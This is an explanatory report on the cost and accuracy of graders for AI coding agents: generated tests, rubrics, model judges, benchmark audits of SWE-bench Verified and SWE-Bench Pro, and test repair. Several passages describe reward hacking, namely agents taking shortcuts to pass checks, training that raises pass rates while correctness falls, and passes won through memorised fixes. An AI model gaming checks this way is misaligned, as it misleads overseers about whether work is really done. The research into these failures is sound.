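A developer can often get better results from a model by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt, but this requires a grader to choose among the attempts. The researchers had two small, open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, each write 16 patches for every one of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. For each model and problem, each grader scored the 16 patches and picked the highest-scoring one, which counted as a solution if it passed the developers' hidden tests.

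For three of the graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explored the code and prepared material for each problem. For the first, it wrote tests, which a program then ran on the patches. For the second, it wrote its own fix as a reference patch, and GPT-5 rated how closely each candidate patch resembled it. For the third, it wrote a rubric, usually with about 20 criteria, and GPT-5 marked each criterion as met or unmet.

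Two other graders needed no preparation. One used GPT-5 to read the bug report and a patch and estimate whether the patch was correct. The other compared the text of the 16 patches and chose the one most similar to the rest.

| How the patch was chosen | Up-front cost per problem | Cost per patch | Total for 16 | Solved (Qwen3-32B) | Solved (Qwen3-Coder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | none | none | none | 22.6% | 39.6% |
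| Similarity to the other patches | none | – | – | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Judge with no prepared material | none | – | – | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agent-written tests | $0.499 | $0.001 | $0.515 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Agent-written reference patch | $0.640 | $0.006 | $0.736 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Agent-written rubric | $0.245 | $0.003 | $0.293 | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | – | – | – | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The 64 cents for a reference patch paid for up to 50 steps of work, while the other two kinds of material were limited to 30. With this longer version, Qwen3-32B solved 36.6% of problems, slightly more than the 35.0% in the main comparison.

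### The break-even point between tests and rubrics

The tests cost about twice as much as the rubric to prepare and a third as much to use. Putting these prices into the break-even formula gives

n* = (0.499 − 0.245) / (0.003 − 0.001) = 127

Tests therefore become cheaper only beyond 127 runs of the same problem, about eight times as many as the experiment used. The researchers rounded the cost per patch to a tenth of a cent, so the actual break-even point could be anywhere from about 85 to 254 runs. The reference patch never breaks even with either alternative because it costs more both to prepare and to use.

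The tests also led to worse choices. Choosing among Qwen3-32B's patches with tests solved 7.0 percentage points fewer problems than choosing with the rubric, and 5.2 points fewer with Qwen3-Coder's patches, or 35 and 26 problems out of 500. The tests also did worse than the judge with no prepared material, by 3.5 and 1.2 points. Each of these percentages has a standard error of about two points, so the gap with the unprepared judge could be chance. The gap with the rubric is less likely to be chance, especially as it appears with both models.

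The research suggests that generated tests are brittle. They have to run properly in the project's environment and separate good patches from bad ones. If five patches pass every test, the tests give no reason to prefer one, but a rubric with 20 weighted criteria can still rank them.

A developer who goes beyond 127 runs would therefore have to weigh the saving against solving fewer problems. With 1,000 patches per problem, tests would save about $1.75 per problem. If using tests still meant solving seven percentage points fewer problems, it would be the better choice only when a solved problem was worth less than $25.

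The rubric's advantage over the unprepared judge also comes entirely from better choices of patch. If that judge costs 0.3 cents per patch, the same as marking a rubric, the rubric never repays its up-front cost of 24.5 cents through cheaper grading. But it raises the share of problems solved by 3.5 to 4 percentage points, which works out to $6 to $7 per additional problem solved.

A poor rubric, however, can be worse than none. When GPT-5 chose among Qwen3-Coder's patches using rubrics from the strongest models, its picks solved about 54% of problems. With rubrics written by Qwen3-32B, they solved about 43%, compared with 50.2% without a rubric. Results also fell when Sonnet wrote rubrics from the bug report alone, without access to the code. They dropped by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches, which removed the whole advantage over judging without a rubric, and by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's.

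The choice of judge made less difference. With the same rubrics, GPT-5-mini's picks solved 52.6% and those of GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting solved 55.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. For this kind of task, a buyer would do better to pay for a strong model to write the rubric and use a cheaper one to apply it.

A developer with many tasks could also train a small model to write the rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 2,000 of Sonnet's rubric-writing sessions, and after training, the model's rubrics led to better choices than its earlier ones. The sessions would have cost about $490 at 24.5 cents each, and the training used 32 high-end graphics processors. The developer would recover these costs over later tasks, because each new rubric would be cheaper to write.

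Combining the generated tests with the rubrics worked better than using either alone. The combination would cost about 74 cents to prepare plus 0.4 cents per patch, or 81 cents for 16 patches.

### When a patch passes the tests but fails the rubric

The rubric scores mostly agreed with the developers' tests. A randomly chosen patch that passed the tests would have a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen patch that failed about 89% of the time. But some patches that passed the tests scored below 0.7 out of 1.

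To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the rubric's criticisms on 100 problems, with the developers' tests and fix as a reference. It judged 54% of them useful. Most of these pointed out that the patch had missed the root cause or failed to handle an unusual case. It attributed the other 46% to faults in the rubric, such as demanding one particular solution, repeating another criterion or contradicting the task.

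A rubric can catch errors that tests miss. In one case, Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, crashed when a user placed a small chart inside a larger one and saved the figure with its margins trimmed. Qwen3-32B's patch prevented the crash by reporting that the small chart had zero size. The patch passed the developers' tests, but the small chart could then end up out of position in the trimmed figure. The rubric required the fix to preserve the small chart's position and size.

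The same rubric also has the opposite fault. Three of its 22 criteria describe nearly the same step, attaching the figure to the small chart before calculating its size. A patch that correctly fixed the problem another way could lose marks on all three.

The 54% figure is weak evidence that rubrics are right when they disagree with tests, because no person checked GPT-5's classifications and GPT-5 had also marked the rubrics. The figure does show that failing a rubric is a poor reason by itself to reject a patch that passes human-written tests. The developers' own fixes averaged only 0.82 on rubrics written by Sonnet.

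### How much compute a training task uses

Sixteen runs are too few to repay the cost of the generated tests, but a lab training a model makes many more. At 320 runs, the tests would cost 82 cents per problem and the rubric $1.21. The 39-cent difference is tiny compared with the cost of the runs.

In August 2025, Mechanize expected an agent to use about 500,000 tokens per attempt at a task within a year, up from about 100,000 at the time. It priced these tokens at $15 per million, then the public price of xAI's Grok 4, so each attempt would cost $7.50. Using the task once, with 64 attempts, would cost $480, and using it five times would cost $2,400.

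Mechanize argues that laboratories should spend on tasks in proportion to this figure, because saving money on a task lowers the value of all the computing power used to train on it. By this reasoning, spending only $100 on a task that uses $2,400 of computing power would make little sense. The company, which sells carefully built tasks, predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and turn away from mass-produced ones.

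The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) made a lower estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. He put the computing cost of training on a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 runs at 10 cents to $1 each. Replying to a comment that pointed him to Mechanize's article, he agreed with its direction but thought it overstated average spending "by maybe 10x or more".

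The two agree fairly well on the number of runs, since 320 falls within Greenblatt's range, but they disagree about the price of each run. Greenblatt expects many training tasks to be smaller and use fewer tokens. He also says that public prices include a markup and could easily be three times what a laboratory pays for its own computing power. He expects laboratories to spend about a tenth as much on tasks as on training with them, because they can increase their purchases of computing power faster than their production of good tasks. He accepts that the gap is smaller for the hardest software tasks, and that laboratories may pay high prices for some of them.

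Their disagreement affects how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a $300 audit can catch a fault that would make training on a task useless. If that training costs $2,400, the audit pays for itself when at least one task in eight has such a fault. With 320 runs at Greenblatt's highest price of $1, training costs only $320, and the audit pays for itself only if at least 15 tasks in 16 have one.

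### What laboratories pay for tasks

In January 2026, Barber and Denain reported prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare cases of especially complex software tasks reaching $20,000. These prices partly test the predictions. Mechanize predicted a few thousand dollars per task, and a tenfold reduction would make that a few hundred, so the reported range covers most of the span between the two predictions. The prices also leave out tasks that laboratories generate themselves, and many cheap ones could bring the average well below $200.

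Dividing these prices by 320 runs gives 63 cents to $6.25 per run, or 8% to 83% of the $7.50 that Mechanize allows for computing power. These figures overstate the cost of grading, because the prices also cover the instructions and usually the environment.

Some environments cost far more than a single task. Barber and Denain cite a price of about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Spread over 200 tasks with 320 runs each, the website copy adds $100 per task, or 31 cents per run, and the Slack copy adds $1,500 per task, or $4.69 per run. If the Slack copy supported only 20 tasks, it would add $47 per run, which is more than the cost of having a person review each run for 20 minutes.

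The up-front cost also depends on whether other buyers can use the task. Two founders of companies that build environments said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A task that costs $2,000 with exclusive rights might cost $400 to $500 without them, or as little as $1.25 per run, but the buyer's competitors could then train on it too.

### Break-even points at these prices

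The table below shows how many runs a ready-made check takes to repay its price when it replaces a model judge or a person. The judge prices are for Sauron, which searches a run for evidence, using either a cheap model or an expensive one. The person takes 20 minutes at $100 an hour. The calculation assumes that the whole task price pays for the check and that running the check costs nothing.

| Price of the check | Replaces a judge at $0.08 per run | Replaces a judge at $2.98 per run | Replaces a person at $33 per run |
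|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2,500 runs | 67 runs | 6 runs |
| $2,000 | 25,000 runs | 671 runs | 60 runs |

At 320 runs, either the $200 check or the $2,000 check easily repays its cost if it replaces a person. PaperBench's rubrics can likewise pay for themselves within about ten submissions. If a check replaces the expensive judge instead, only the $200 one pays off at 320 runs. Neither comes close to paying off if it replaces the cheap judge.

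Part of the price would remain even without a ready-made check, because judging a run also requires a task and usually an environment. If only half the price pays for the check, every break-even point falls by half, and the $2,000 check almost breaks even with the expensive judge at 320 runs. Sauron also needs written criteria, and including their cost would favour the ready-made check further.

A laboratory may not get 320 useful runs from a task. Training compares better and worse attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always completes. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At $7.50 per run, that many attempts would cost $480 or $960. One interviewee said a laboratory might discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. A model that improves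 quickly may reach that point before the task has repaid its up-front cost.

Tasks for measuring progress can collect thousands of runs, so even the $2,000 check could be cheaper than the expensive judge.

### Screening existing tests by machine

All these break-even points fall if automation makes the checks cheaper to prepare. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) automates one part of the preparation, screening existing tasks for unclear instructions and unsuitable tests, but it does not write tests.

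The team first tried screening by hand. Seven software engineering researchers labelled 840 tasks over seven weeks, with two people on each task, using the same scale as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified. The work took about 882 hours, a little over one hour per task. The labellers often disagreed about whether an issue was clear or a test adequate, and all reported burnout. The team estimates that OpenAI's campaign took about 2,265 hours, or 4.5 hours for each of the 500 tasks OpenAI kept.

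SPICE handles the two questions separately. To assess clarity, a model reads the issue using instructions based on reasons that OpenAI's human labellers gave. To assess the tests, another model reads the issue, the developers' fix, the tests and a compact map of the project's code. SPICE runs each assessment three times and takes the majority verdict.

Labelling 1,000 tasks this way costs $5.10, nearly all of it for assessing the tests, compared with about $100,000 by hand. However, Oliva and colleagues elsewhere put the cost at up to 51 cents per task, or $510 per 1,000 tasks, which is still about 1/200 of the cost of human labour.

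The savings are most convincing for checking whether an issue is clear. SPICE matched the majority of OpenAI's labellers on 87.3% of a 110-task sample when judging clarity, but on only 68.5% when judging the tests. Reviewers who examined its verdicts directly accepted 60% of those about tests. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would give 50%. SPICE's most common mistake was to reject simple but valid tests.

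SPICE's verdicts are still somewhat informative. Oliva and colleagues compared them with the results of 25 leading coding systems on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The median success rate was 44% on tasks whose tests SPICE accepted and 32% on tasks whose tests it rejected. SPICE's three explanations also agreed more often when its verdict was right, so a buyer could send tasks with conflicting explanations to a person. If 30% of 1,000 tasks needed a one-hour review at $100, the total would be about $30,000, which is much more than the $5.10 for SPICE alone but far less than the $100,000 for having a person review every task.

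Automatic screening also lets developers afford to discard most of the tasks they collect. Oliva and colleagues labelled 6,802 tasks from 291 projects and kept the 2,164 labelled as having both a clear issue and adequate tests. This cost between 2 cents and $1.60 per task kept, depending on which of their two prices is right. But because so many of the verdicts about tests were wrong, some of the selected tasks probably still have faulty graders.

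### Generating the tasks and tests together

Newer systems automate more of the work. *SWE-Nexus* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) built 600 programming tasks from 105 repositories in six programming languages without human labour. Its agents select tests from a repository, run them to see which functions they exercise, and describe the behaviour that the agent being graded has to implement. Most earlier pipelines, such as SWE-bench, instead take each task from a past change to the code. SWE-Nexus can also combine several tested behaviours into one larger task, as it did for 484 of the 600.

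The best current agent solved 37.8% of the tasks in a single attempt, so the tasks are difficult enough to separate current agents. In many cases the method still relies on earlier human work, because a repository needs good tests before an agent can select them.

*CLI-Gym* (2026) generates tasks in which an agent has to repair a broken software environment from the command line. Its pipeline used 2.3 billion tokens to produce 1,655 tasks with unit tests from 29 Python repositories. That is about 1.4 million tokens per task, or $2.80 at an assumed $2 per million. By comparison, 93 contributors produced Terminal-Bench's 229 tasks. Some successful CLI-Gym runs had to be removed from the training data because the agent had used a shortcut or the task was trivial, so a working test does not guarantee a useful task.

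The price per task can also be misleading if it leaves out failed attempts. *EnactToM* (2026) generates tasks that test whether agents can keep track of what others know. Generating one candidate costs 74 cents. The pipeline then checks that the task is solvable, confirms that it tests the intended ability and measures its difficulty. Only about one in 13 candidates passes, so each usable task costs $9.70, which is still much less than $200.

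People who buy and build environments say that cheap generation has not yet produced a dependable supply of good ones. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that everyone has a model quickly write a copy of a website, and the result is usually too buggy to be useful. A founder said making a grader resistant to reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Chae and colleagues generated website copies for $5 each, and about a quarter of the validators that people reviewed judged tasks wrongly, which supports these complaints.

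Those errors can cost more than the generation. If one validator in four is faulty and each faulty one wastes $2,400 of training, the average loss is $600 per task. At Greenblatt's lowest price of 10 cents per run, 320 runs cost $32, so the average loss falls to $8. A laboratory using small models on short tasks can therefore accept rough graders whose errors would be far too expensive in a large training run.

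In September 2025, Greenblatt expected automation to reduce these costs gradually, rather than suddenly when models reached some particular level of ability. He thought models would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly by themselves, and would first become useful assistants to the people doing that work.

### When judges get cheaper too

Cheaper models lower the cost of both writing tests and judging each run, so the number of runs needed to break even can rise or fall.

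Scale AI's figures show how falling model prices can make tests take more runs to repay their up-front cost. If prices fell by half, preparing the tests would cost 12.7 cents more than preparing the rubric, down from 25.4. Marking a patch against the rubric would cost 0.15 cents, but running the tests would still cost 0.1 cents because that cost is for machine time. The break-even point would double to 254 runs. If model prices fell to a third of their original level, marking a patch against the rubric would cost the same as running the tests, and the tests would never break even.

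The effect is stronger when people write the test, because its cost then depends on their wages and does not fall with model prices. In the earlier table, replacing Sauron's expensive model with the cheap one raises the break-even point of a $200 check from 67 runs to 2,500. The cheaper judge is somewhat less accurate, so a buyer would also have to count the extra wrong verdicts.

A test repays its cost much sooner when it replaces human review than when it replaces the 8-cent judge. If a test costs $10 to generate, including failed attempts, and replaces a $33 review, it repays its cost on the first run and would save more than $10,000 over 320 runs. Replacing the 8-cent judge over the same number of runs would save only about $15, which is less than the cost of having a person check one disputed verdict.

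## Whether tests written in advance give the right verdict

The break-even points assume that a ready-made check is right as often as the judge it replaces. Audits of two widely used coding benchmarks have found many tests that are right less often than that, and repeating the measurement doesn't remove their errors.

### How mistakes repeat

A fixed test repeats its mistake on every similar fix, as it did with the thirteen Django patches. If a judge instead made independent mistakes, wrongly rejecting one good run in ten, taking the majority of three verdicts would reduce that rate to 2.8%.

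A judge's mistakes are seldom independent from one run to the next. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for faulty tests in coding benchmarks. It counted a test as faulty only if both models flagged it, and it ran the pair twice with identical instructions. Of 75 tasks known to have faulty tests, the pair missed 14 on the first run and missed 12 of those 14 again on the second. Repeating the judgment helps with random errors but not with a bias that affects every run.

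A test's consistent mistakes can distort a ranking because they don't affect every agent equally. A faulty test will pass an agent that happens to make the same choices as the original developers and fail one that solves the problem another way.

### Narrow, broad and weak tests

A test is too narrow if it accepts only one of several correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a program that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user wanted the diagrams to show the types declared in the code. The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, and their tests load that function by name. An agent can produce correct diagrams and still fail because its code has no function with that name.

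A test is too broad if it checks for something that isn't in the instructions. SymPy's function nthroot_mod finds numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder. A user reported that it sometimes left out zero. The developers fixed this together with two other problems in the same function, and their tests cover all three. The agent's instructions describe only the missing zero, so an agent that fixes only that problem will fail.

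A test is too weak if it accepts incorrect work. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to how Django passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the developers' fix converts it first. The original test tried only a password that was already text, and 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches would fail if the password were stored as a number.

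Tests that are too narrow or too broad cause false fails, and tests that are too weak cause false passes. It can be hard to avoid one fault without introducing another. For example, the request to change Django's password handling, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. Testing with a numeric password closes a gap in the tests, but somebody could object that the new test is too broad.

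### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

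The audit, published in February 2026, found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). By OpenAI's percentages, the tests were too narrow in 49 problems and too broad in 26, and the other 7 had other faults. All 82 had passed OpenAI's 2024 screening.

If nobody could solve those 82 problems without knowing the tests, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. However, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django setting called edit_only, which the instructions did not clearly request. The model's reasoning included the fact that this setting had appeared around Django 4.1, which it could have learned from the release notes.

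OpenAI then looked for more evidence that models had seen the problems in training (contamination). It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to get another model to reproduce what it had memorized. A judge model rated each answer, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the solution to the other model. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the problem and the developers' fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix when given a short piece of the description.

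Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. A model that remembers the developers' fix can supply a detail that the instructions omit, so it can pass a narrow test through memory rather than skill. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, so it stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI competes with the other companies whose models it examined. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. The examples show that all three models, including OpenAI's own, were trained on some of the material. But OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so its evidence doesn't show how much contamination raised the scores.

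### How many of the 500 tasks are faulty

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, and faulty tests are one reason models fail, so the sample was bound to contain an unusually high share of them. If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty. The other 362 probably include fewer narrow or broad tests, because o3 solved them consistently, but they may well include weak tests, which make a problem easier to pass.

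That minimum is higher than the 5% to 10% error rate that Brand and Denain (2025) estimated for Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*. They found 85 problems that none of the five leading submissions had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Also applying it to problems that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

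The two organisations suspected faults in similar numbers of problems but disagreed about how many were faulty. If Brand and Denain's 35% applied to OpenAI's 138 problems, about 48 would be faulty, or just under 10% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain had tried to count strictly, and warned that reviewers who relied more on a project's own conventions would find fewer faults. OpenAI used many more reviewers, which may be why it found more faults. Epoch AI still gives the 5–10% estimate on its page about the benchmark.

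Aggarwal and Hu examined all 500 tasks. They had two models judge, from the instructions and tests alone, whether every reasonable fix would pass. On tasks set aside to measure their accuracy, the models caught 89% of those with known faults and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Across the benchmark, they flagged 117 tasks, or 23%, and correcting for those error rates barely changes the result. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least nine in ten submissions solved, which confirms that a sample of hard problems exaggerates the overall rate.

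Their accuracy figures come from clear cases, and the models couldn't see the rest of the project's code, which might settle a detail that the instructions leave open. The true share of tasks with tests that are too narrow or too broad could therefore be somewhat above or below 23%, but it is unlikely to be as low as 5%.

We can learn little about weak tests from these estimates. To find such tests, Yu, Cao and colleagues generated extra tests, some designed to catch deliberately incorrect fixes that the original tests accepted. They ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the top 30 submissions. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had logic errors and 35 only partly fixed the problem. An earlier project,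 *UTBoost* (2025), also added tests, which rejected 92 of 584 patches that had passed the original ones, or 15.7%.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks in several programming languages, but it also takes its tests from the history of existing projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026).

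An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In the first, agents that could read the project's code and run its tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and their verdicts put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

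The faults included misleading instructions as well as the three kinds of bad test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

People and agents differed most over weak tests. Engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and agents in 4.1%. An automated audit may therefore miss many false passes even if it finds most false fails. The filter also skipped 445 tasks, which neither group reviewed, so the total could be higher than either count.

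OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than six months after making it. It named no replacement but called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, rather than more tests borrowed from existing projects.

### Audits as a late part of the up-front cost

Most of the faults in these tests were already there when the benchmarks were released, so the cost of finding them later is part of the cost of building a sound grader, even if it is recorded as maintenance. Contamination, however, can grow after release, and even a perfect test would not prevent it.

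The February audit needed at least 828 reviews, and the engineers' part of the July audit needed 1,430. SPICE's human labellers took about half an hour per review. At that pace and $100 an hour, these reviews would have cost about $41,000 and $72,000, or $83 for each task in SWE-bench Verified and $98 for each in SWE-Bench Pro. These figures leave out the second checks and the agents, and a careful review could easily take longer.

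An extra $83 raises the price of a $200 check to $283. When that check replaces the expensive version of Sauron, which costs $2.98 per run, the break-even point rises from 67 runs to 95, still well below the 320 runs Mechanize expects a training task to get. The extra cost matters more to someone who plans to use each task only a few dozen times.

Because the audit came eighteen months after SWE-bench Verified was released, developers spent that time comparing models with faulty tests. The delay had one advantage, which was that by 2026 reviewers could look at many attempts by strong agents. A narrow test is much easier to recognise when reviewers see it fail a correct solution than when they only read the test.

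### Patches that pass but can't be merged

Even a sound test covers only part of what people want from a piece of work. For its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed all of the developers' tests in 38% of its runs, but when METR reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, none was ready to merge.

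Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one did not work properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one usable, about a third of the time the original work took. These were rough estimates by people who had not written the original code. Both projects have unusually high standards, so the gap might be smaller elsewhere.

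METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026; "PR" means pull request) reports a larger study with better-qualified reviewers. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

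The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had once merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, it counted as 50%, because 34 is half of 68. The adjustment reduced the gap between the models' average test score and their lower average merge rate from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

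Only some of the rejected patches were false passes, meaning that they failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, which the tests were never meant to measure. In those cases the mistake is reading a test score as the share of issues an agent can resolve without help.

METR gives several reasons not to treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had a single attempt, while a human developer can revise a patch after a review. Better instructions might remove many of the style faults. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. Newer models may also do better.

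METR found few false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR did not choose the patches at random, and its reviewers were deciding whether to merge them. They could reject a working patch for being badly written, whereas OpenAI's engineers were asking whether the test was fair. Maintainers may also take for granted a convention that the instructions never mention.

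The study also shows a weakness in having people judge each run. Experienced maintainers turned down almost a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted, so one reviewer's verdict on one patch is not a firm standard either. METR needed the human patches as a baseline to interpret the reviews.

### Repairing a test and regrading saved work

The best reply to these findings is that a developer has to repair a faulty test only once. The repair corrects future verdicts, and regrading saved work, as Terminal-Bench does, corrects past ones too. A developer can improve a judge's instructions in the same way, but correcting past verdicts then means paying for a new judgement of every saved run.

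Aggarwal and Hu tried this on 108 of the tasks their models had flagged in SWE-bench Verified:

1. They collected 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions that had failed the tests for the new behaviour but broken nothing else.
2. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened any requirement that the instructions left open. It saw the developers' fix but none of the agents' patches.
3. A program confirmed that the new tests still failed on the unrepaired code, and that the developers' fix and other patches that had passed before still passed.
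4. They ran the new tests on the saved patches.

In one task, Django's login form had lost its limit on username length, which should appear in the web page as 255. The original test checked for the number 255 inside the program, so it failed some agents that had stored the limit as text, even though this produces the same page. The repaired test checks the page, and 22 of the 23 regraded patches passed.

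Loosening any test lets more patches through, whether or not the test was faulty. Aggarwal and Hu therefore repeated the experiment on 79 tasks that neither model had flagged:

| Tasks | Instructions for the repair | Failed patches | Passed after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Shown the judges' criticisms, may decline | 2,186 | 61% |
| Flagged | No criticisms, may decline | 2,186 | 49% |
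| Not flagged | No criticisms, must loosen one requirement | 417 | 29% |
| Not flagged | No criticisms, may decline | 417 | 0% |

The difference between flagged and unflagged tasks suggests that many of the flagged tests were rejecting good work. The 0% for unflagged tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. The model that left those tests unchanged was also one of the two judges, so its decisions partly repeated its earlier judgments.

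Looking for faulty tests cost about 7 cents per task, and the main round of repairs cost $7. Regrading all 2,186 patches would cost about another $7, at a third of a cent of machine time each. Sending the same patches to Sauron would cost about $6,500, at $2.98 each, and paying people to spend 20 minutes on each patch would cost about $73,000.

These results also give rough error rates for the wrong-verdict formula. Thirty submissions on 500 tasks make 15,000 graded runs. The repaired tests passed 1,331 patches that had failed, so false fails of this kind (q) make up at most about 9% of runs. The 2,184 patches that *SWE-ABS* rejected, from a slightly different set of submissions, suggest that false passes (p) make up about 15%. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the average score, but they affect different agents. Counting the 1,331 patches as successes would change the rank of 28 of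 the 30 submissions.

Both figures are uncertain because a repair can introduce new faults. One loosened test, for a change that moved Pylint's saved data to a new folder, accepts almost any folder with "pylint" in its path, including unsuitable ones. By contrast, Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their strengthened tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were too narrow and needed correcting. Repaired tests therefore have to be tried on both good and bad solutions, as *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does. It gives a set of tests full credit on a task only if they reproduce the original problem, reject every incorrect patch and accept every correct one.

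If a test is too broad, it may be better to add the missing requirement to the instructions than to change the test, but then the agents have to run again. Repairing a test doesn't remove contamination. Documentation and readable code would also still be hard for a program to check, so METR's gap would remain even if every test were sound.

Regrading also comes too late if a laboratory has already trained a model on the false verdicts. Benchmark maintainers can publish corrected scores, but editing the test doesn't correct the model.

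## How long a fixed check lasts

A test that works well today can become unreliable as agents change. Training rewards any run that passes, so if an agent finds a way to pass without doing the task, training makes that shortcut more common. Picking the highest-scoring of many attempts also favours runs that exploit flaws in the test.

Protecting a check against shortcuts is part of upkeep, M in the cost formula. In the earlier examples, M was a single sum, such as one $200 repair. If agents keep finding new shortcuts, M grows with the number of runs and the agents' ability.

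### Rising scores and falling correctness

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out how training on a fixed, faulty check can make a model worse. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training in which an automatic check supplies the score.) If a is the share of runs that pass and h is the share of those passes that are really false, then

share of correct runs = a · (1 − h)

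Training raises a, the share of runs that pass the check, but nothing keeps h, the share of passing runs that are wrong, from rising too. If a rises from 50% to 60% while h rises from 20% to 40%, the score improves by ten points, but correct runs fall from 40% to 36% of all runs.

A laboratory can't tell from its training records alone whether a fixed check is passing wrong answers. The records could contain the same prompts, answers and scores whether all the passing answers were correct or some were wrong, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two cases. Someone has to add outside information, for example by examining some of the passing answers.

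Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace a series of digits according to given rules, using a check that covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After training, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers also audited a random quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct it, 95.2% were correct. Real audits would probably help less, because this was a toy task with a built-in shortcut and the audits were error-free.

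Human audits would also cost more. If half of a task's 320 training runs pass and a person audits a quarter of those for 20 minutes each, the 40 audits cost about $1,300 at $100 an hour. The cheap version of Sauron could do them for $3.20, provided the agent can't fool it too.

### Upkeep as a cost per run

Suppose a check needs a repair costing R after every k runs. Upkeep then adds R/k to the cost of each run. Compared with a grader that needs no upkeep, the check breaks even at

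n* = (F1 − F2) / (v2 − v1 − R/k)

In the first invented example, the test costs $390 more to build than the model judge and saves 10 cents per run, so it breaks even after 3,900 runs. If it needs a $200 repair every 3,000 runs, repairs take up 6.7 of those 10 cents, and the break-even point rises to 11,700 runs. If it needs one every 2,000 runs, it never breaks even.

### A monitor revised during training

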